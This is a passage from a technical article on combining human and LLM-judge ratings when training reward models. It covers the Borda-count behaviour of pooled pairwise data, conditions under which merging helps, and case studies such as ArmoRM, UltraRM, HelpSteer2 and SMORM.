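HelpSteer's prompts are on average more than three times as long as UltraFeedback's. A flexible reward model could use length as a clue to the source, even if nobody gave it that information. Suppose, for illustration, that long prompts account for 60% of the human ratings and 1% of the judge's, and that the sources disagree about A and B as before:

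| | Human ratings | Judge ratings | Merged score for A | Merged score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 21,000 | 2,400 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Short prompts | 14,000 | 237,600 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The reward model has learned two standards for the same label. It mostly applies the humans' standard to long prompts and the judge's to short ones, although the length of a prompt may be unrelated to what its author finds helpful.

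An ordinary test would probably miss this problem. If the developer tested the model on unused ratings from the same two datasets, the model would predict both sources well because it had learned to tell them apart. A better test would use new prompts of both lengths, with ratings from both sources for every answer.

### Pooled pairwise choices and the Borda count

In pairwise data, an offset cancels out because the same source judges both answers in a comparison. But a choice doesn't record how much better the winner was, which changes how the reward model combines conflicting standards.

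Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, changing the reward $r_y$ of any answer $y$ can't lower the loss, which requires

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ beats } z)=\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

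The left side is the Borda count of $y$. The right side increases with $r_y$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must get a higher reward.

This ranking can contradict the average of the sources' scores. In the next example, humans make 60% of the comparisons for each pair, the judge makes the other 40%, and each source always picks the answer it scores higher.

| | Humans' score | Judge's score | Average score | Borda count |
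|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

A has the highest average score and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. But pairwise training gives B the highest reward, at about 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first because both sources always prefer it to C, whereas the judge always prefers C to A. If the data didn't include C, A would rank above B.

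Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues explain that two groups of raters can split their choices the same way even though their average scores differ. Suppose each rater picks the answer they score higher, and 60% pick the first of two answers. If those raters prefer it only slightly and the other 40% strongly prefer the second, the second answer has the higher average score. If the 60% have the strong preference and the 40% the slight one, the first answer has the higher average score, but the choices are still split 60 to 40.

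The Borda ranking can be preferable to the average because it tends to favour answers that most raters find acceptable and limits the influence of a source with extreme scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that following the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the two rankings agree when the hidden context acts like random error with the same distribution for every answer. Systematic differences, such as one source preferring short answers, don't meet this condition.

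Real training only approximates a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model free to give each answer any score, and comparisons between answers drawn at random from one pool. Several results show what can happen otherwise:

- Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of rewards can reproduce the choices, training finds the closest fit and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. The merged ranking therefore depends on which pairs each source happened to compare.
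- Near-duplicates can change the rewards, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the example, adding a near-copy of C would raise B's Borda count to 0.80 and leave A's at 0.60.
- Replacing each pair's votes with the majority choice before training produces a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. In the example this puts A first.
- A reward model with limited flexibility can even rank one answer below another that every rater considers worse.

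Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons are labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. These labels have different names, but a reward model trained on all of them has the same problem as one trained on two kinds of helpfulness. The researchers gave the trained reward models pairs of safe and harmful answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something dangerous.

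| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched the crowd's helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model scored between the other two on both tests. It kept most of the ability to recognise helpful answers but chose the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs.

The researchers then trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the merged data. A developer could treat a drop like this as a sign that a dataset mixes standards, even without a record of who labelled what.

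### When more data outweigh the bias

Merging two labels reduces random error. A reward head trained on 35,000 human ratings may learn some of their noise, and adding the judge's 240,000 ratings can help if the two sources have similar enough standards.

For a linear head, which multiplies each of $d$ features of an answer by a weight and adds up the results, there is a simple condition. It relies on these assumptions:

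- Each source's true scores are a linear function of the same $d$ features.
- The features have the same distribution in both datasets.
- Individual ratings vary around the source's true score with variance $s^2$, independently and equally for both sources.
- Each dataset has many more ratings than features, and training uses ordinary squared error.

Let $D$ be the mean squared difference between the two sources' true scores. The aim is to predict the humans' true scores. A head trained only on human ratings has no bias, and its mean squared error comes entirely from noise:

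$$\frac{s^2d}{n_h}$$

A merged head has less noise but moves towards the judge's scores by a fraction $n_j/(n_h+n_j)$ of the difference. Its error is

$$\left(\frac{n_j}{n_h+n_j}\right)^2D+\frac{s^2d}{n_h+n_j}$$

Merging helps if the second expression is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives

$$D<s^2d\left(\frac{1}{n_h}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)$$

ArmoRM's heads use 4,096 features, so with the same dataset sizes the right side is $0.134s^2$. Its square root is about $0.37s$, which is how far the sources' true scores can typically differ before merging does more harm than good.

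If ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.2, the tolerated difference is about 0.07, or 0.3 points on HelpSteer's five-level scale. In the two-answer example, the sources differed by 0.25. If that difference were typical, merging would help only if $s$ were above 0.68, but ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Merging would therefore make predictions of the human scores worse.

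The condition is the same for predicting the judge's scores, so under these assumptions merging helps with both sources or with neither. If the sources had identical standards, merging would reduce the error for human scores from $0.117s^2$ to $0.015s^2$, but the error for the judge's scores only from $0.017s^2$ to $0.015s^2$.

More exact calculations support the result. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) gives a formula for the error of a merged linear model when the two datasets can differ in noise level and feature distribution. It reduces to the expression above when both are equal. The tolerated difference would rise only to $0.39s$ if the judge's ratings had no noise, and would fall to $0.29s$ if their standard deviation were twice that of the human ratings.

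Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, analyse a similar model without assuming that the ratings greatly outnumber the features. For these sizes, their result implies that merging helps with any number of judge ratings if the typical difference is at most $0.36s$. The simpler formula gives a limit of $0.34s$ for a very large number of judge ratings, so the approximation is reasonable.

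The condition is less reliable for reward models with more adjustable parameters than ratings. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) studies linear models that have more features than data points and fit every label exactly. Pooling can increase their error when the labels are noisy enough, even if the two sources are identical.

The condition also treats a constant offset as a real disagreement, although an offset may not affect rankings. A developer who mainly wants to rank answers should remove it before measuring $D$. The condition concerns only how well a head predicts a source's scores, and those scores may not be valid measures of helpfulness.

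### Rescaling and source indicators

The simplest option between a fully merged head and separate heads is to rescale each source's ratings to the same average and spread before merging. This removes differences in severity, but it assumes that both sources rated equally good answers. If UltraFeedback's answers are better on average, rescaling will remove that real difference too. Rescaling also can't fix a reversed ranking. In the two-answer example, both sources already have the same average and spread, so the merged scores would stay at 0.53 and 0.72.

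Another option is to give the reward model a source indicator, an extra input that identifies who produced each rating. If the indicator can only add a constant to the score, it corrects for differences in severity but not for reversed rankings. If it can change the weight of every feature, the model can learn both rankings, and a linear head is then equivalent to two separate heads. In either case, the developer has to choose a setting for the indicator when scoring new answers, such as "human" to predict a human rating.

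In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which all raters share a set of learned features, but each has separate weights for combining them. The model needs only a few labelled examples from a new rater. The same design could treat crowds, experts and LLM judges as raters. The paper's analysis suggests that a model that ignores who gave each label generally needs less data when raters agree, but that using this information can improve accuracy when they disagree.

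### Partial pooling

Partial pooling lets the sources have different weights but penalises the difference. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, developed a version for combining a small, high-quality dataset with a larger and possibly biased one. For human and judge ratings $y$ of answers with features $x$, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{humans}}(y-x\beta)^2+\sum_{\text{judge}}\big(y-x(\beta+\gamma)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$$

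The human weights are $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is the difference between the judge's weights and $\beta$. With $\lambda=0$, the two sources have separate heads. As $\lambda$ grows, $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero and the heads merge.

A simpler method is to train two heads separately and average their scores. Suppose the sources typically differ by $0.5s$, which is too much for full merging. Under the assumptions of the previous condition, the errors in predicting human scores would be:

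| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings only | $0.117s^2$ |
| All ratings merged | $0.205s^2$ |
| Human ratings merged with 10,700 judge ratings | $0.103s^2$ |
| Average of two heads, with 70% of the weight on the human head | $0.081s^2$ |

Merging everything increases the error by about 75%, but the weighted average reduces it by about 30%. These weights and numbers of ratings are the best possible for each method, and choosing them requires knowing the true difference between the sources, which a developer must estimate in practice. Chen, Owen and Shi show that, with at least five weights to estimate and enough data, one of their methods still has a lower expected error than using the small dataset alone, however biased the large one is. The improvement becomes very small when the bias is large.

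For pairwise choices, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model the judge as following the human reward plus a deviation of its own:

$$P(\text{judge picks } a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b+\text{deviation})}}$$

This works only if the deviation is restricted, for example to length and formatting. If the deviation can depend on every feature the reward uses, the judge's labels provide no information about human preferences, because the deviation could explain any choice. Du and colleagues used the model to decide which comparisons a judge should label. In tests with 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data, their method reduced a measure of loss from imperfect rewards by 29.1% compared with a similar method that did not account for having to estimate the deviation.

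They also warn against correcting a judge once and then trusting it everywhere. A judge's errors may cancel out on the pairs used for the correction but not on a new selection of pairs.

### Rater-effect models

Psychologists have their own models for separating the quality of an answer from the habits of its raters. In the many-facet Rasch model, several features of the rating process affect each score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and LLM ratings of summaries:

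$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of getting a high score on attribute $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from score $c$ to the next one. Increasing a rater's severity by 1 divides the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.7 for every summary.

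A developer could fit this model to both sources and train a reward head on the estimated qualities. But using a single $\theta_i$ for each answer assumes that the sources agree on quality and differ only in severity. If they rank answers in opposite orders, the estimates can only be a compromise. The 2026 study avoided this assumption by fitting separate models for humans and LLMs. Comparing the two sets of $\theta_i$ would show how far the sources disagree after allowing for severity.

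Even severity may be impossible to estimate if the sources have no answers in common. Adding 1 to the quality of every UltraFeedback answer and 1 to GPT-4's severity would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data can't show whether GPT-4 judged good answers harshly or poor ones leniently. Having both sources rate a shared set of answers would solve this problem, and those ratings could also be used to estimate $D$.

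Sources also differ in ways other than severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted many-facet Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed from human raters in severity, in how they used the rating scale, in how they treated individual questions, and in how they responded to the group that a comment targeted. Correcting only for severity would leave the other differences in the merged labels.

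## Reward models trained on merged and separate labels

The condition under which merging helps assumes linear heads and evenly spread noise, so it is only a rough guide to real reward models. Several teams that trained reward models on labels from more than one source treated HelpSteer's and UltraFeedback's "helpfulness" columns in different ways.

### ArmoRM's 19 heads

When Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM in 2024, they noticed that HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both had a helpfulness label, and that HelpSteer's correctness looked much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. They kept all four labels separate because they came from "different judges following different rubrics", namely HelpSteer's annotators and GPT-4. ArmoRM has 19 heads, which they trained on eight datasets:

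| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Five qualities of code answers, such as readability |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
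| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own |

They started with a reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, that several of them had helped train on pairwise choices. They removed its output layer and froze the rest, called the backbone. The backbone turns each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ into a fixed list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, and each head $k$ combines those numbers using its own weights, $w_k$. They rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1, with 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one.

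No answer had all 19 ratings. A HelpSteer answer had five, for example, so the training loss skipped the other 14:

$$\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{ratings available}}\big(w_k\cdot f(x,y)-r_k\big)^2$$

Because the backbone never changed, this amounts to 19 separate regressions. The head for HelpSteer's helpfulness would have been the same without UltraFeedback. Keeping the labels separate therefore kept GPT-4's biases out of that head, but it also meant that 240,000 GPT-4 ratings did not help reduce the noise in 35,000 human ones.

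Separate heads also make mistakes about scale less harmful. The ArmoRM paper gives UltraFeedback's scale as 1 to 10, but GPT-4 scored the four attributes from 1 to 5 and used ten points only for the overall score. The paper mentions five levels elsewhere, so this may just be a slip in the write-up. If the team did rescale the attributes as if they ran to 10, a top score of 5 became 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate head would still rank answers in the same order. A merged helpfulness head would have learned to score the answers GPT-4 rated highest below those that HelpSteer's annotators gave a middling 2, which becomes 0.5.

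The team made one exception to the separation by also training UltraFeedback's instruction-following head on the maths dataset's ratings. These ratings were only 1% of that head's training data, but they were probably a larger share of its data on maths answers, so they could have had more influence on its scores for those answers.

### A gate that merges the scores later

Nineteen scores can't rank two answers until something combines them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did this in two steps.

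The first step was a correction for length. Most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose answers, so the team subtracted a multiple of HelpSteer's verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's answers. The correction uses a head trained on human ratings to adjust heads trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it assumes that the verbosity scale used by HelpSteer's annotators also applies to UltraFeedback's answers. That assumption is probably safer for length than for most attributes. But the correction also removes any real advantage of longer answers, such as being more complete.

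The second step added a gate, a small neural network that reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The gate can give most of the weight to safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, or favour heads related to helpfulness when a prompt asks for help with maths. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

The team trained the gate on about a million pairwise choices from ten datasets. UltraFeedback supplied about a third of them and HelpSteer less than 4%. The rest included community votes, crowdworkers' choices and comparisons of code. The gate's input did not identify who made each choice, so it had to learn a compromise between the sources, as any merged head does. It could also learn to recognise a dataset from the style of its prompts and apply that dataset's standard. ArmoRM therefore still merges the sources,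 but at a later stage, in the gate. The separate heads remain useful because a developer can inspect their scores or use one of them without the gate.

The team tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. "Chat" pairs a good answer with a bad one, "Chat Hard" pairs two answers that are closer in quality, and "Reasoning" covers maths and code.

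| RewardBench category | Starting model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The gain of 5.4 points is large, but we can't attribute it to keeping the labels separate, because the team didn't train a version with merged helpfulness heads. ArmoRM also used absolute ratings, the length correction and the gate, which its starting model did not. The gate alone could plausibly explain much of the gain, since Cao and colleagues raised LLM judges' agreement with labels by about as much just by reweighting their attribute readings. Training the merged version would have taken little compute, because the team fitted the heads on a CPU and trained the gate on a single GPU.

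### Four ratings averaged into a new "helpfulness"

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, merged labels in a different way. It introduced Directional Preference Alignment, which lets a user choose how much to trade helpfulness against verbosity. The reward model had ten outputs, five for HelpSteer's labels and five for UltraFeedback's. But to train a language model with it, the researchers defined "helpfulness" as the average of UltraFeedback's instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They took verbosity from HelpSteer and did not use HelpSteer's own helpfulness output.

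This avoids mixing two sources under one name, but it gives "helpfulness" a third meaning. UltraFeedback's truthfulness rubric gives full marks to "I don't know", so that answer could score higher on the average than on UltraFeedback's helpfulness label alone.

The user's preference is a pair of weights, $v_1$ for helpfulness and $v_2$ for verbosity, with $v_1^2+v_2^2=1$. The reward is

$$R=v_1\times\text{helpfulness}+v_2\times\text{verbosity}$$

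In training, $v_2$ ranged from 0 to about −0.71, so the reward never encouraged length. For each prompt, the team sampled five pairs of weights, generated 16 answers for each pair and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer from each group. They repeated this for four rounds, with different prompts in consecutive rounds.

The team's own reward model scored the resulting model higher at every trade-off than a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the two methods were roughly level. The team suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences. Any reward model with a "helpfulness" score carries this risk, because training can raise the score without improving answers as much by another judge's standard.

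### Pooling human choices with GPT-4's labels

The best case for merging comes from UltraRM, the reward model by Cui and colleagues. They trained one version only on UltraFeedback, using the average of GPT-4's four attribute scores to decide which answer was better. For another, they added about 410,000 comparisons from three human preference datasets. Both versions output a single score, and all the test labels came from people.

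| Test set | Comparisons added from the same dataset | UltraFeedback only | With human datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 92,858 | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 198,556 | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | None | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Average | | 66.8% | 71.0% |

On one reading, pooling succeeded, since accuracy rose by four to seven points on three test sets and didn't fall on the fourth. A developer whose users resemble the people behind these datasets would have good reason to merge them.

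But the model may only have learned how each new group of people judges its own kind of answer. WebGPT also consists of human choices, so if the extra data had taught the model something general about what people prefer, accuracy should have risen there too. It changed by 0.1 points, which is well within sampling error for a dataset of about 19,600 pairs. The model could also easily tell the datasets apart, since answers average 37 tokens in the summarisation data and 305 in UltraFeedback. Summarisation had the largest gain.

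The WebGPT result makes the second reading more convincing, although a model that learns to judge summaries gains a useful skill as well as one group's taste. Cui and colleagues interpret this result more favourably, as evidence that UltraFeedback's labels already transfer well to new data. They didn't test either version of the model on unseen GPT-4 labels, so we don't know whether adding human choices made it worse at predicting GPT-4's choices.

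### Changing the label but not the answers

Cui and colleagues also trained a third version, for which they kept the human datasets but replaced GPT-4's averaged attribute scores with its single overall score. The answers and the judge stayed the same. Accuracy was almost unchanged on Anthropic Helpful and SHP, fell by one point on summarisation, and fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on WebGPT.

The choice of label mattered most on the test set that had no matching human training data. On the other three, the human choices probably made up for any weakness in GPT-4's overall scores. A developer who tested only on datasets used in training could miss the effect of changing a label.

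The drop could come from less reliable overall scores, even if the two labels measure the same thing. GPT-4 gave overall scores to one answer at a time but scored the attributes with all four answers in the prompt. Cui and colleagues suggest that this made the attribute scores more consistent. More consistent labels could produce a better reward model.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained separate 70B reward models on two kinds of label from the same annotators. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated both answers to each prompt, then said which they preferred and by how much. The best model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. Further training the ratings model on preferences raised the score to 93.7.

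Combining preferences with helpfulness ratings helped in this case. Both came from the same people judging the same answers, and the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. The preferences also added information, because annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The result suggests that labels can complement each other when they reflect nearly the same standard, but it doesn't show that labels from a crowd and an LLM judge would do so.

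The team also compared a model trained on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, which scored 92.4, with one trained only on helpfulness, which scored 93.0. The difference is small, but separate heads for correctness and the other attributes didn't help on this benchmark. This fits the near-identical helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2, which leave a correctness head with little new to learn.

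### One base model trained on different datasets

Another way to compare sources is to train the same base model on each dataset in turn. *HelpSteer2* reports results for Llama 3 70B trained on four human-labelled datasets:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
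| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

The most striking gap is the 22.7 points between reward models trained on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, even though the two datasets have the same five label names and almost the same score levels. The model trained on HelpSteer, the older dataset, scores close to chance (50%) on safety and reasoning.

This gap is weak evidence about what the labels mean, because nearly everything else changed too. *HelpSteer2* had more ratings per answer and stricter filtering. It drew most of its prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT instead of business tasks, and its answers came from several generations of models and some human writers. The comparison does show that matching names and rubrics don't guarantee similar reward models.

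*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares human and GPT-4 labels more directly. Its reward models had separate attribute heads and were trained on either 20,000 answers rated by humans, from HelpSteer2, or 240,000 rated by GPT-4, from UltraFeedback.

| Base model | Benchmark | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 55.8 | 50.6 |
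| Gemma 2B | RM-Bench | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | RewardBench | 66.0 | 76.3 |
| Mistral 7B | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 57.2 |

At 2B, the reward model trained on human labels scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, though it had only a twelfth as many labels. Both scored close to chance, and the UltraFeedback model was slightly below chance on safety and reasoning. At 7B, the UltraFeedback model scored 10.3 points higher than the human-label model. The 2B model may have been unable to learn much from GPT-4's scores, or the 7B model may have made better use of UltraFeedback's wider range of answers. The datasets also differ in prompts, answers and rubrics, so neither result shows which source has the better labels.

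### When the test has the same source as the training data

The benchmark can also favour one source of labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues noticed that people decided some of the correct answers in RewardBench's Chat Hard category and GPT-4 decided the others. They compared their best model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgments.

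| Part of Chat Hard | Source of the correct answers | Trained on human labels | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets where people had set the answers, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on those where GPT-4 had set them. The models also differ in their base models and other training data, and the subsets contain different kinds of answers. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if both models had learned the same general notion of quality. Skywork seems to have learned to predict GPT-4's choices in particular.

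This matters for several comparisons in this area because many of them use RewardBench. ArmoRM's largest gain over its starting model was also on Chat Hard. Part of that gain may reflect better prediction of GPT-4's judgments, since UltraFeedback supplied much of ArmoRM's training data. A developer comparing merged and separate heads should therefore report accuracy separately for each source of test labels, because a single average could make either approach look better just by including more tests from one source.

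### Sharing a backbone but not a head

Developers can also give each set of labels its own head but train a shared backbone on all the labels. Labels from one source can then improve the features that another source's head uses, which can't happen in ArmoRM because its backbone is frozen.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this design with their method, SMORM. One head learned from pairwise choices in Unified-Feedback, a large collection, while other heads learned attribute ratings from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. The table shows the attribute heads' RewardBench scores with and without joint training.

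| Base model | Attribute ratings | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped in all four cases. For Gemma, the head for pairwise choices also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 with HelpSteer2 and from 68.2 to 72.8 with UltraFeedback. Training on labels from one source can evidently improve predictions of labels from another, even when each has its own head. But joint training also added 40,000 pairwise choices to the HelpSteer2 models and 400,000 to the UltraFeedback ones, so the attribute heads may have benefited from the extra data however it was combined. The study did not train a single merged head on both kinds of label.

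Simply averaging the scores of separately trained models was less reliable. The team used such an average to pick the best of many candidate answers, and a larger reward model graded the picks. The average did worse than the pairwise model alone because the attribute model was weak, but it did help when used for reinforcement learning. Averaging two models is a good compromise only if the weights reflect how good each model is.

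An 8B version of SMORM with a gate added, trained on 20,000 HelpSteer2 ratings and 80,000 pairwise choices, scored 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories, the same as ArmoRM. ArmoRM was trained on about 585,000 ratings and a million choices. SMORM's base model was a newer version of Llama, but the result still suggests that strong performance doesn't require as many datasets or heads as ArmoRM used.

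Instead of assigning heads to labels in advance, *MiCRo* (2025) learns several heads as a mixture, so that each can specialise in a different kind of preference. These are the accuracies of a single-head model and five learned heads on HelpSteer2's attributes:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 78.4% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 79.1% | 88.2% |
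| Head 1 | 81.1% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 82.9% |
| Head 2 | 82.7% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 72.1% | 83.6% |
| Head 3 | 66.0% | 61.1% | 65.4% | 82.2% | 92.8% |
| Head 4 | 63.8% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 92.1% |
| Head 5 | 81.1% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 84.9% |

On every attribute, the best of the five heads beats the single head, though choosing the best after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage. Heads 1, 2 and 5 do well on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while heads 3 and 4 do well on complexity and verbosity. No head does well on helpfulness but poorly on correctness, as we'd expect given that annotators scored the two almost identically.

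Another alternative to separate heads is to include the definition in the reward model's input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) trains a reward model that takes the criterion as input along with the prompt and answer. A single head could then learn that a one-word answer is more helpful under HelpSteer2's guidelines and less helpful under UltraFeedback's, because the input would include the relevant guidelines. In a comparison of training mixtures, the paper's purpose-built datasets generally improved results on other data too. This approach handles differences in written definitions, but not raters' unwritten habits or guidance missing from the published rubric.

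### What a single chosen-or-rejected label leaves out

Many developers use a version of UltraFeedback that replaces the separate scores with one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt, based on either the average of the four attribute scores or the overall score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that this treats a pair scored 1 and 5 the same as a pair scored 2 and 3. It also hides cases where one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful.

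*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested what these combined labels represent by scoring 500 random pairs with three reward models:

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's choice |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM with its usual gate | 74.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM's BeaverTails safety head alone | 45.2% |

The study interprets this as evidence that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality. The two general models' results do support the view that the labels follow a fairly common standard. Skywork's result is more informative than ArmoRM's because ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback and Skywork was not.

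The safety result is weaker evidence. Agreement of 45.2% is only just below chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 50%. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety-related conversations in UltraFeedback, so many pairs may contain two safe answers. Such answers differ little in safety, so the safety head's scores may depend on irrelevant features of the wording. Prompts where the more helpful answer is clearly more dangerous would test the trade-off better. Still, the study illustrates one advantage of separate heads, because nobody could have run this check on a reward model with a single output.

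### Whether conflicts in the labels predict conflicts in training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two simple ways to predict, before training, which labels can be combined: how often helpfulness and a second label conflict, and how closely ArmoRM's scores for the two correlate before preference training. They then trained language models on helpfulness together with each of seven other labels, using a version of DPO with an adjustable weight for each objective.

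The predictors worked well for HelpSteer's human labels. Correctness and coherence rarely conflicted with helpfulness, and training improved both qualities at every weight. At one setting, for example, the average ArmoRM score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 for helpfulness and from 0.636 to 0.706 for correctness. Rewarding concision conflicted with helpfulness in 77.4% of pairs, and training mostly improved one while worsening the other.

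In UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following all correlated highly with helpfulness, but no setting improved both helpfulness and honesty. A developer might conclude that the two need separate treatment despite their correlation.

But the trained models had begun to write long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers with a limit on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and ArmoRM's scores for both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict seems to have come from the models' repetitive writing rather than from incompatible labels. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's scores may correlate more closely with length than HelpSteer's human scores do.

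The contrast between human and GPT-4 labels is also less clear than it looks, because the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback experiments used different base models and trained each model only once. ArmoRM, whose training data included both datasets, graded all the answers, so an independent grader might have found a different pattern.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of these teams had several sources rate the same answers and then trained both merged and separate heads on the results. Suitable data already exist. In MentalAlign-70k, experts and LLM judges rated the same mental health replies for helpfulness. A researcher could train four kinds of reward model on the helpfulness ratings:

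1. One head trained on all the ratings.
2. One head for the experts and another for the judges.
3. Two heads trained on random groups of ratings, the same sizes as the expert and judge groups but ignoring who gave each rating.
4. Two heads with a penalty on the difference between their weights, as in partial pooling.

The random groups are an important control because splitting the data leaves each head with fewer ratings, which increases noise even if the sources agree perfectly. If the expert head predicts new expert ratings better than the merged head does, and the random heads don't, experts and judges probably have different standards. If the merged head predicts them better, the extra ratings help more than separating the sources does. The test conversations should be new to all the models, and the researcher should first remove differences in severity, since the judges gave higher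 helpfulness scores than the experts.

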